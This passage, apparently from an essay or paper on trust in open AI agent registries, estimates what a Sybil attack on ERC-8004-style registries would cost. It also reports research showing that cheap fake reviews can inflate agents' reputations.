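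Open registries for AI agents already come close to this. More than 550,000 agents had registered on blockchains by October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. Suppose each had a separate, honest owner, and a new registration cost roughly 3 to 13 cents, as in AgentValve's prototype. An attacker could then register enough agents to make up a third of the new total for between $7,000 and $34,000.

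Reputation doesn't solve this problem. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong and Li, 2026) studied ERC-8004's registries on three blockchains and flagged reviewers who seemed to belong to Sybil campaigns. Removing those reviewers' feedback left 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no valid feedback. The flags rely on accounts receiving their first money from the same source, which suggests common control but doesn't prove it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study also found that one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. The median fee for submitting such a rating was at most $0.055.

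An open group can still limit what strangers can take from it, or weight them by what they deposit. It can also keep its members anonymous and give each person one unlinkable tag. That requires an issuer who checks that no one enrols twice, so the guarantee again depends on attribution. Here s is the number of tags a determined person can obtain.
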